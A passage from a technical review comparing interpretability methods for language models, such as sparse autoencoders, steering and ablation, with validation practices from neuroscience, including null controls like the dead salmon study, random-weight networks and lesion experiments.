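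Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in crosscoders that another team had trained independently with the original penalty, so an exact replication would not have revealed the flaw and would have seemed to confirm the first set of chat-only latents. They found the problem by asking how the loss could produce the result and then changing the loss. They tested only the middle layers of small models, and they cannot tell whether a chat-specific latent represents a new concept or an old one that the chat model uses in new situations.

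### Matching latents across model families

Comparing unrelated models is harder than comparing two versions of one model. Unrelated models have different activation spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions, so cosine similarity between their decoder directions is meaningless. Researchers can instead check whether two latents are active on the same text, but they have to align the text because the models split it into different tokens. If one model encodes "replication" as a single token and another splits it into "repl" and "ication", their activations can only be compared at the end of the word.

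*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) is an early example of matching the latents of separately trained SAEs by their activations. According to *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026), such matching pairs only a minority of latents. The unmatched latents may represent real differences between the models, but many would probably have no match even in a second SAE trained on the same model.

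Ognev and colleagues avoid the matching step by training a single dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent, such as number 500, is meant to represent the same thing in all four. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs. Its latents' activations were also 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as those of latents that were trained separately and then matched.

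Much of this agreement results from the training. For about half of the training steps, the active latents are selected jointly for the four models, and the loss also rewards reconstructing one model's activations from another's latents. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that such pressures can inflate the scores, so they also select latents separately for each model. This is necessary because latents in SPARC, an earlier method, were highly correlated when selected jointly but much less so when selected separately.

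The best evidence for shared meaning comes from the labels, because the training did not reward labels for fitting all four models. A single label per latent described the activations about as well as labels written for separate SAEs did. But this comparison included only labels that had already scored at least 0.9 for clarity, so it does not show how many latents share a meaning across the models.

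*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) tests an SAE on a model, OLMo, that was not used to train it. Small adapters first translate each model's activations into a common space, where a single SAE with 32,768 latents selects the 32 most active. The sets of active latents in two models overlapped by about 0.6 (the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either), which means they shared about 24 of their 32 latents. Overlap was just as high for pairs that included OLMo. However, OLMo still needed an adapter, and if the adapters make two models' activations nearly identical, any SAE will select similar latents for both.

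A shared dictionary helps carry labels from one model to another, but separately trained SAEs are a fairer test of whether features recur. Researchers could apply the definition Schlegel and colleagues use for flies, and accept a latent if it is more similar to a latent in another model than to any other latent in its own dictionary. Suppose one SAE has separate latents for contracts, statutes and court rulings, while SAEs for several other models have only a general legal latent. All three would then match the general latent in each of the other models, and researchers would have little reason to think the finer division reflects more than the choice of dictionary size.

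Passing this test would be stronger evidence for a latent than failing it would be against one. Flies of one species develop from very similar genes, so a missing cell type is surprising. Language models differ in their training text and design, and one trained on more computer code may well have features that others lack. Comparing several models trained on the same text from different random starting points would be a better first test, since those models are more like animals of the same strain.

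### Claims about closed models

Outside researchers can run any of these tests on an open model. With a closed model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, they can usually send prompts and read the answers but cannot see the activations, so they cannot train an SAE on it, check when a published latent is active or switch that latent off. They can test predictions about the model's behaviour, but different internal mechanisms may produce the same behaviour.

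Outside teams could test Anthropic's circuit-tracing method on Gemma and GPT-2, but nobody without access to Haiku's weights could repeat the original experiments. If a smaller open model does not show a mechanism that Anthropic found in Haiku, the finding may be wrong, or the smaller model may work differently.

Under the author checklist for NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, other researchers should have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results" even when a model is closed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reproduces this guidance, which allows authors to limit access, for example to registered users. Ordinary chatbot access would not be enough to verify claims about features. A company could let outsiders query activations on its servers, or invite an independent team to train a new dictionary there. It could also repeat its main experiments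 on an open model and publish the weights, data and code, which would let others check the method but not the claims about the closed model.

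## Controls in which there is nothing to find

A method that finds the same components in every laboratory could also find them in data that contain none. Researchers check for this by running the analysis on null controls, which lack the claimed structure, so anything it finds is a false positive.

### The dead salmon

The best-known null control in neuroscience used a dead salmon. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put the fish in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to work out what emotion each person was feeling. Photographs appeared for 10 seconds at a time, with 12 seconds of rest in between.

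Bennett and colleagues used functional MRI (fMRI), which measures a signal related to blood oxygen in small blocks of the brain called voxels. They tested every voxel for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods. They counted a voxel as active if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 0.1% of the time and the voxel belonged to a group of at least three such voxels. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, and several of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

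With 8,064 tests at a threshold of 0.1%, about eight voxels should pass by chance before the grouping rule applies. In a full scan of about 130,000 voxels, about 130 would. The grouping rule removes fewer of these than one might expect, because standard processing blurs the image and makes neighbouring voxels tend to pass together.

Researchers commonly correct for this in two ways. One limits the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. Its simplest form, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a 5% limit for the salmon would require each voxel to pass at about 0.0006%. The other limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. Bennett and colleagues tried both kinds, using a less strict method than Bonferroni for the family-wise error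 rate. No active voxels remained, even when they relaxed the limit to 25%.

Many researchers were not making these corrections. In a later journal article, Bennett and colleagues found that the share of fMRI studies from 2008 that corrected for multiple comparisons ranged from 60% to 75% across five journals. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 presenters had made the correction. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and a Scientific American blogger credits it, in *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, with changing how researchers think about corrections in fMRI.

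The same arithmetic applies to a search through an SAE's latents. Someone who tests 73,728 latents for a link to deception, at a threshold of 0.1%, should expect about 74 to pass by chance.

### Circular analysis

Correcting for the number of tests does not help if researchers use the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this reuse of data double dipping. They ran widely used analyses on noise known to contain no effect, and the analyses still produced apparent effects.

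Suppose a researcher scans people under four conditions, A to D, and selects the voxels that respond more strongly to A than to D. The researcher then uses the same scans to compare A with B in those voxels. Some voxels were selected partly because noise raised their response to A, so A will tend to look stronger than B even if the two have the same true effect. MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, describes a simulation in which this produced a significant difference between A and B (p < 0.01) although the true difference was zero. The distortion disappeared when the voxels were selected using independent data.

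*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example in which recorded neurons fire, on average, as much after a treatment as before it. The researchers divide the neurons into those that fired little at the start and those that fired a lot. Some of the low readings were low by chance, so the second readings for that group tend to be higher, and the reverse happens in the other group. The treatment seems to excite some neurons and suppress others, although it may have done nothing.

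Begley reports in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer* that Kriegeskorte's team found this mistake in 57 of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in one year.

### Clusters in pure noise

Researchers who sort cells into types often make the mistake of clustering the cells by gene activity and then using the same measurements to test whether the clusters differ.

For example, suppose the activity of one gene varies randomly across 100 cells of a single type, following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An algorithm set to find two clusters will split the cells near the middle, into groups of about 50. The upper group averages about 0.8 and the lower one about −0.8, a difference of 1.6. If the groups had been chosen in advance, the standard error of that difference would be √(1/50 + 1/50), or 0.2. The observed difference is eight times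 as large, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵. With 400 cells it would be 16 standard errors, so collecting more data makes the false result look more certain.

Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) showed the problem in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. They simulated 2,000 datasets, each with 100 points of two-dimensional noise, and divided each dataset into three clusters. The ordinary test for a difference between clusters produced far too many small p-values. They note that Seurat, a popular program for analysing single cells, includes a function that tests clusters without correcting for this.

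Holding back some of the data does not solve the problem. Suppose a researcher clusters 50 of the cells in the example, assigns the other 50 to the nearest cluster and tests only those. The held-out cells above the cut still average about 0.8 and those below it about −0.8, because the researcher assigned them to groups by their own gene activity. The difference is now five to six standard errors, still far beyond any usual threshold.

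Gao and colleagues instead calculate how unusual the difference is among datasets that would have produced the same clusters. In one of their illustrations, the averages of two clusters lie 4 units apart. If the clusters are moved closer together or further apart, the algorithm still finds them at any distance of 2.8 or more. The test therefore compares the observed 4 only with distances of at least 2.8, because smaller distances would not have led to this test. On pure noise, the test produces false positives at the intended rate. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) extended the approach to tests of a single gene.

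The method assumes that the noise follows a bell curve with the same spread for every measurement, which may not be true of real gene counts. It also tests only whether two clusters have different true averages. If cells vary along a continuum, the two ends have different averages, and the test should detect this even though there is no gap between them. So a significant result is evidence against a single uniform population, but it does not show that the clusters are separate types.

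Researchers can also fit a model of a single population to the data, simulate new data from it, cluster them in the same way and check whether the real clusters are more distinct. In the one-gene example, cutting a single bell curve in half accounts for about 64% of the variance. Splitting two equally large groups centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, accounts for about 92%, so the real clusters would stand out. If each standard deviation is 1, the point at which the two peaks merge, the split accounts for only about 68%. A researcher with few cells could easily miss the second group, so a negative result does not prove that there is only one.

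Several recent tools build such checks into the clustering. *CHOIR improves significance-based detection of cell types and states from single-cell data* (2025) notes that most popular clustering tools include no significance test, so they may return too many or too few clusters. *A knockoff calibration method to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA-sequencing* uses knockoffs, artificial variables that imitate real ones but carry no true signal. If clusters differ no more in the real genes than in the artificial ones, the algorithm has probably split a single population.

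### SAEs on random transformers

Interpretability researchers can make a null control by replacing the model's trained weights with random numbers. The new network has the same architecture and processes the same text, but it has learned nothing.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made three random versions of each model. In the first, they redrew every weight at random but kept the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the model's input) and the matching output weights. The third was the model before training.

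Another control had even less structure. It used the trained model but replaced every token's embedding with fresh random noise, so "Paris" had a different vector each time it appeared.

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on each version and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. To score each latent's automatically generated label, they showed a language model texts with certain tokens marked. The model had to predict, from the label alone, whether the marked tokens activated the latent. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

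In the largest model, the label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise control stayed near 0.5. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar for the two versions. In the smallest models, the random versions had noticeably lower label scores. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who could use such scores to tell a trained one-layer model from a random one.

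One likely reason is that text already has the structure SAEs are designed to find. In a random network with fixed embeddings, every "Paris" starts as the same vector, and a latent that detects this vector will get a good label. Random layers can preserve this structure. If an activation is the sum z₁f₁ + z₂f₂, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives z₁(Wf₁) + z₂(Wf₂), which is the same sparse sum with new directions. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but in toy experiments random networks sometimes made their inputs look even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve the structure of the text or add to it.

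The latents from trained and random networks did differ in how widely their activation was spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. A latent that responds only to "Paris" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if the latents there respond to more abstract things, while in random models it stayed low.

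Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average label score is not enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned. They do not claim that SAEs find no more in trained models than in random ones. The comparison with the salmon is also inexact, because a latent for "Paris" in a random network correctly describes the activations, while the activity in the salmon's brain was only noise. The noise control is a closer equivalent, and its label scores were near chance, as they should have been. But the scores can't be used to separate structure that the model learned from structure that was already in the text.

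This also helps explain why trained and untrained chess models differed so clearly in Karvonen and colleagues' tests. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts may not be sparse the way words are. The scoring probably matters too, because Karvonen and colleagues checked latents against specific facts about the board, which a model has to work out from the moves, while a label score can be high for any pattern that a language model can describe.

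### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent stay random. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
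- In the soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move, but it must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

They trained all of these on 500 million tokens of web text, using activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. If the usual metrics measure how well an SAE has learned the model's features, ordinary SAEs should do much better than the baselines.

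An ordinary SAE had an average label score of 0.90, versus 0.87 for the best baseline. It scored 0.72 versus 0.69 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.72 versus 0.73 on causal editing with the RAVEL test. A successful edit in RAVEL might change the country the model gives for Paris to Japan while leaving the language as French.

The probing score comes from the frozen-decoder baseline and the other two scores from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline achieved all three. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active latents.

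| | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on sparse probing, so the differences are larger than the raw scores suggest. The frozen encoder has only about 62% of the ordinary SAE's advantage over guessing, and the frozen decoder about 87%. Across all three layers, ordinary SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, even though each kind had only three runs. These metrics can therefore detect some of what training adds, but not reliably.

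The high probing scores partly reflect the size of the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues point out that some of 73,728 latents will match a concept by chance, which is the multiple comparisons problem again. A fair baseline has to search just as many latents, and their baselines do.

Another weakness of the editing scores is that they average whether the chosen fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail the first test and pass the second. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance but still scored 0.485 for editing, while the trained SAE of the same type scored only 0.527. A tie between trained and frozen SAEs on that layer is therefore weak evidence about either. The scores on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B are more informative because they cover a much wider range.

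### How much a frozen SAE can still learn

One objection is that the soft-frozen decoder isn't really random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can put 0.6 of its length into any perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature. Training could therefore give a soft-frozen latent a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. The encoder is also free to learn, and it determines when the latent activates, which is what the label score measures.

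Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with any starting direction. This is correct, but it rules out only a close match. A similarity of 0.6 could still be enough for many edits.

Stricter versions of the control address part of the objection. With the limit raised from 0.8 to 0.95, a latent could reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with a new direction. Causal editing fell from 0.728 to 0.681, sparse probing from 0.659 to 0.637, and explained variance from 0.785 to 0.691. But when the decoder was frozen, editing fell to about 0.55, not far above the score for doing nothing. Learned directions seem to matter for editing, though a small movement provides much of the benefit.

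Sparse probing depends on activations, not decoder directions, so the frozen decoder's good probing score mainly reflects its trained encoder. The frozen encoder is the better null control for probing and labels. It scored worse on both, and only about 30% of its latents had label scores above 0.7.

These results also do not show that ordinary latents are wrong. When a metric scores good and bad dictionaries similarly, a high score is weak evidence that a dictionary is good and no evidence that it is bad. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluation of SAEs, not SAEs as an approach. Their evidence that SAEs miss features comes from the synthetic data, where they knew the true features.

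### Choosing what to randomise

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that these problems extend well beyond SAEs. Other researchers have obtained plausible explanations of random networks with most of the main interpretability methods, including some that rely on interventions. The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the seed or the sample of data, or the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.
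- Misspecification: none of the explanations that the method allows fits the model well. An SAE would fail in this way if the model did not store information as sparse directions.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim, for example when researchers show that they can read a concept from the activations but claim that the model computes it.

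The salmon result was an estimation error, and a standard correction removed it. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deeper problem for AI, and comparison with random networks cannot solve it. Suppose two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either is on. An explanation that includes only A predicts the output perfectly, and so does one that includes only B. Both could easily beat a random network, so the comparison would not help a researcher choose between them.

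Null models are more useful against the fourth kind of failure, as long as they remove the right thing. The table lists several that the paper proposes and the kind of question each can help answer.

| Null model | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and text | Does the result need any training? |
| Layers random, embeddings trained | What the model learned about individual tokens | Do the layers add anything? |
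| One block of layers random | The rest of the trained model | Does the result depend on that block? |
| Partly trained model | What the model learned early on | When does the result appear? |
| Activations rotated at random | All distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |
| Labels shuffled | The model and its activations | Is the classifier fitting chance patterns? |

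The choice of control also depends on the method. Rotating the activations is a sensible control for claims about single neurons, but it is nearly useless for SAEs because an SAE trained on rotated activations should find the same latents in rotated directions.

To get a p-value, researchers run the same analysis on the real model and on B null models, and calculate

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

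If three of 100 random models score at least as high as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, which is just below 0.05.

The paper applies this test to probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations. In the first experiment, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model. They did much better than chance at every layer, but they did not significantly outperform probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights at any layer. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger sample of reviews might have given a clearer result.

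In the second experiment, probes identified parts of speech, and only those on BERT's middle layers did better than those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain this information. Much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives the random layers, so the test measures what the trained layers add.

The third experiment shows most clearly why the choice of null matters. Researchers had previously reported that language models contain a map of the world, because probes can predict a place's coordinates from the activations. In Pythia-160M, the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Trained layers raised this slightly, while random layers reduced it to about 38% by the end of the model, leaving a clear gap between the two in the final layers. The model's layers do learn something about geography, but a comparison with guessing would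 also attribute to them what was already in the embeddings.

### Random networks and random brains

Neuroscientists also need null models that keep everything except the structure in question. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) estimates that more than 3,000 studies of brain networks over the previous decade may have presented known facts as new discoveries, because they did not test their results against models that already included those facts. A random network with trained embeddings is the kind of benchmark Rubinov recommends, since a new finding has to go beyond what the embeddings already explain.

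Controls in which there is nothing to find probably transfer to AI better than any other validation practice from neuroscience, and they work better there than in their original field. Interpretability researchers can copy a model exactly and randomise one part at a time, whereas nobody can randomise a living brain's connections while keeping its cells and sensory input the same. The dead salmon had no heartbeat and hardly moved in the scanner, so a null result from it cannot show how many false positives heartbeat and movement would cause in a living person. Neuroscientists can also shuffle labels or simulate noise, but the accuracy of a simulation is limited by their knowledge of real brains.

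Testing a claim against random networks takes modest compute for small models. Each SAE in the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so a test with 20 random networks would take about ten days. Controls for a probe take much less compute, because some need only one pass through the model.

Comparison with a random network can show that a result depends on training, but a latent that mixes two learned features would pass that test as easily as a latent for one. Most published comparisons also average over many latents, while researchers usually want to know about a particular one. They could use the random network to estimate a false discovery rate. Suppose 600 of 1,000 latents from a trained model have label scores above 0.8, and so do 450 of 1,000 from a random one. Up to about three-quarters of the 600 could then be latents that would score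 that high without training the model, and researchers could not tell which from the label scores alone.

Adding the entropy measure should help. Latents from the random networks had good labels but responded to few tokens, while latents from the noise control responded to many tokens but had poor labels. A latent that has a good label and responds to many different tokens is therefore a better candidate for something the model has learned.

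## Perturbing neurons and perturbing features

A model may not use a latent even if the latent has a good label, reappears in every run and outperforms every null control. To find out whether a brain or a model relies on a component, researchers have to change the component and see what happens.

### Necessity, sufficiency and double dissociation

Neuroscientists can silence a group of neurons with a drug or light, destroy it permanently, or stimulate it with electricity or light. Silencing tests whether the neurons are necessary for a behaviour, and stimulation tests whether activating them is sufficient to produce it. Either effect is specific if other behaviours stay the same.

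A component can be sufficient without being necessary. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, gives the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, two brain regions that control quick eye movements in primates. Electrically stimulating either region makes the eyes move. But an animal that loses one region eventually recovers, and has lasting trouble only if it loses both. A researcher who destroyed one region and tested the animal a month later could wrongly conclude that the region had nothing to do with eye movements.

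Specificity is also easy to misjudge. Suppose silencing region A makes a mouse worse at telling smells apart but does not affect its running. Region A may be specialised for smell, or telling smells apart may be the harder task, which any damage would affect first. If silencing region B impairs running but not smell, difficulty cannot explain both results. This pattern, in which each of two components affects one behaviour but not the other, is called a double dissociation.

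### Silencing a region and destroying it

Silencing and destroying the same region can give opposite answers. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied Nif, a small region in the zebra finch brain. Nif sends signals to HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the bird's song. They injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into Nif in five birds. The birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had degraded into something like the babbling of a young bird. The same injection 300 to 500 micrometres above Nif had no effect, so the drug had probably not worked by leaking into HVC.

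Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif completely in five other birds. When these birds began to sing again two days later, their songs were much the same as before.

To see what happened in between, the researchers recorded from HVC in 11 birds while they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain. In four of the birds, they destroyed more than 80% of the target. Activity in HVC dropped sharply at once, then recovered over the following hours. Some of the first songs after the damage were badly degraded, but the song was back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity during singing was back to normal by the third. HVC's activity changed more in birds that had lost more of Nif.

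So HVC can produce the song without Nif, but not immediately after it loses Nif's input. Silencing Nif disturbed HVC, which is downstream, and the disturbance looked like a loss of Nif's own function. Otchy and colleagues call a region permissive if a behaviour needs its activity at that moment but gets no essential information from it. An instructive region supplies information or computation that the behaviour depends on.

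They found the same mismatch in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Muscimol in the motor cortex severely impaired the five rats tested, while other rats performed normally when tested five to ten days after that area was destroyed. One rat went through both procedures and showed the same contrast.

These are small groups of animals. In later experiments, described in *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, 200-millisecond pulses of light on the connections from Nif to HVC during singing did not measurably change the song in four birds. The disruption in the earlier study may therefore depend on how long the input is missing.

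Recovery after permanent damage is ambiguous too, because the brain may have found another way to produce the same behavior. According to *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, permanently muting many of HVC's inhibitory neurons disrupted song for 30 to 90 days. The birds eventually sang almost as before, although some HVC activity remained abnormal. A researcher who examined only the recovered song would miss both the disruption and the lasting change.

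### Stimulating chosen neurons

Ordinary optogenetics activates every illuminated cell that has the light-sensitive protein. Holographic stimulation splits a laser beam into many small spots and aims each one at a chosen cell, while a microscope records how the surrounding neurons respond.

Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, used this method on the part of the mouse cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. They trained mice to lick a spout whenever they noticed the stimulation. They then targeted groups of 5 to 200 neurons and counted how many became active, on average a little under half. Mice began to notice the stimulation when about 14 neurons were active, and detection stopped improving at about 37. As the stimulated neurons became more active, their neighbours became less active.

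This is a very small number of neurons, but we can learn little from the result about what those neurons normally do. Dalgleish and colleagues chose them for clearly containing the light-sensitive protein, without regard to what they responded to. The mice had also learned to report the stimulation itself, and they needed fewer neurons with practice. Sufficiency here means that an animal can learn to use almost any few dozen neurons as a signal.

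In *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues (2026) tracked the effects of stimulation into other brain areas. They activated groups of 3 to 20 cells in one visual area of the mouse and trained a classifier to tell which of two groups they had activated. Using only the activity of neurons outside that area, the classifier was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The stimulation therefore sent distinguishable signals to other areas, though fairly weak ones.

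They then stimulated neurons that all preferred lines at the same angle, and applied a decoder trained only on responses to real images. This tests whether the artificial activity resembles what the brain produces when the animal sees such a line, which Dalgleish and colleagues' experiment did not test.

That resemblance is hard to achieve. *Spatiotemporally precise optogenetic activation of sensory neurons in freely walking Drosophila* warns that brief optogenetic pulses are unlikely to mimic the natural activity of their target cells, though they can still reveal a lot about a circuit. Researchers often describe natural activity as a surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible activity patterns. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* calls a perturbation "within-manifold" if it changes activity in a way consistent with the circuit's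 natural patterns. Such a perturbation may still be unnatural, because natural activity also moves across the surface in particular directions. *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations* therefore suggests also distinguishing perturbations that follow these movements from those that do not.

The effect of stimulation also depends on the dose. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* reports that stimulating neurons with the same preference in the mouse visual cortex can have opposite effects on the rest of the network, depending on how many are stimulated. An experiment at a single dose could therefore support either conclusion. Artificial stimulation can still evoke natural patterns of activity, as *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*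 reports. That paper also uses a model network to show how neurons can respond to a regular train of light pulses without copying its rhythm.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

All of these problems could in principle come from the messiness of brains. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided that messiness by applying neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand completely. They used an exact simulation of the 3,510-transistor processor in an early Atari games console, and treated the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its behaviours.

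Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and some of these transistors were necessary for only one game. By the usual reasoning, a transistor that was necessary only for Donkey Kong would be a "Donkey Kong transistor".

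Jonas and Kording point out that this is nonsense. Each transistor is part of a simple operation, such as adding two digits, and is not specialised for Donkey Kong. One game happens to need that operation at startup while the others do not. With a different set of games, the same transistor would appear to have a different function.

Even a double dissociation can lead to wrong labels. If disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, it is still wrong to call them the Donkey Kong transistor and the Space Invaders transistor. The experiment correctly shows what each transistor affects, but that doesn't justify naming a component after the behaviour that fails without it. Jonas and Kording think lesions would be more informative if they could make the processor repeat a single operation, such as one kind of sum. This is easier to do with a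 language model than with an animal, because researchers can write prompts that differ in only one respect.

### How researchers ablate and steer latents

To perturb a latent, researchers change its activation and pass the edited vector to the rest of the model. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe a common procedure that Anthropic researchers had used in 2024. The SAE first reconstructs the activation vector x, and the researcher stores the reconstruction error. The researcher then fixes, or "clamps", latent j at a chosen value α, reconstructs the vector again and adds the stored error back. Everything except latent j cancels out, so the result is

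new x = x + (α − zⱼ)dⱼ

where zⱼ is the latent's original activation and dⱼ its decoder direction. Setting α to zero ablates the latent, and setting it to a high value steers the model towards whatever the latent promotes. Adding the error back is important, because otherwise the model's behaviour could change just because the SAE reconstructs imperfectly.

If an activation vector is (1.7, 1.7) and a latent has direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 1.95, ablating the latent subtracts 1.95 times its direction and leaves (0.53, 0.14). If the latent's activation never exceeds 2 on ordinary text and a researcher clamps it at 20, ten times that limit, the original vector instead becomes (12.53, 16.14), which is about 8.5 times as long and points almost exactly along the latent's direction. Most of the other information in the vector remains, but it is tiny by comparison.

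Ablation, which sets latents to zero, is a stricter test of completeness than steering. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) notes that steering a few latents can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many. Ablation removes the concept's influence only if the researcher has found all the latents that carry it.

However, the two ablation scores in SAEBench, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, measure the effect on separate classifiers without running the rest of the language model. They can therefore show how information is divided among latents, but not whether the model uses it. SAEBench's test of removing dangerous knowledge does run the model, but it clamps latents to negative values, which a ReLU encoder cannot produce.

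Setting a latent to zero may be unnatural on a particular input, although ablation looks safer because most latents are zero on most inputs. If a model represents "dog" whenever it represents "golden retriever", removing only "dog" creates a combination that no text would produce.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

In the best-known steering experiment, from May 2024, Anthropic researchers clamped a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its highest observed activation. The latent was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it. When asked about its physical form, the altered model answered that it was the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the altered model for a day, and it brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

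This was good evidence that the latent's direction has a strong and recognisable effect on the model's output. The effect also matched the label, which researchers had based on when the latent was active. But the activation was ten times the normal maximum, so the result doesn't show that the latent has the same effect at ordinary levels. Similarly, if a strong electrical current makes a muscle twitch, the twitch proves that a path exists from the electrode to the muscle, but not that the brain uses that path during ordinary activity.

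Clamping also activates a latent at unnatural times. A latent for a bridge is normally active on a few words in a few texts, but a clamped latent is equally active on every word. To learn what the latent normally does, a researcher would do better to ablate it on texts where it is active, or to raise it to a typical value at a single suitable word.

### Steering compared with simpler methods

A single vivid example does not show how well latents steer in general. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering on 500 concepts, taken from the public labels of SAE latents for two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they gave the model ten ordinary instructions and tried to make it include the concept in its answers.

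A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one for each concept using half of the instructions, and reported the score on the other half.

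They also measured how well each method detects a concept in text, using AUROC (guessing gives 0.5). The averages over the four layers were as follows.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
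| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting means telling the model to include the concept. The difference-in-means direction is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. A linear probe learns the direction that best separates the two kinds of text. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a direction for detection and steering together. These directions came from 144 examples per concept, while the SAEs were trained without labels, which put them at a disadvantage.

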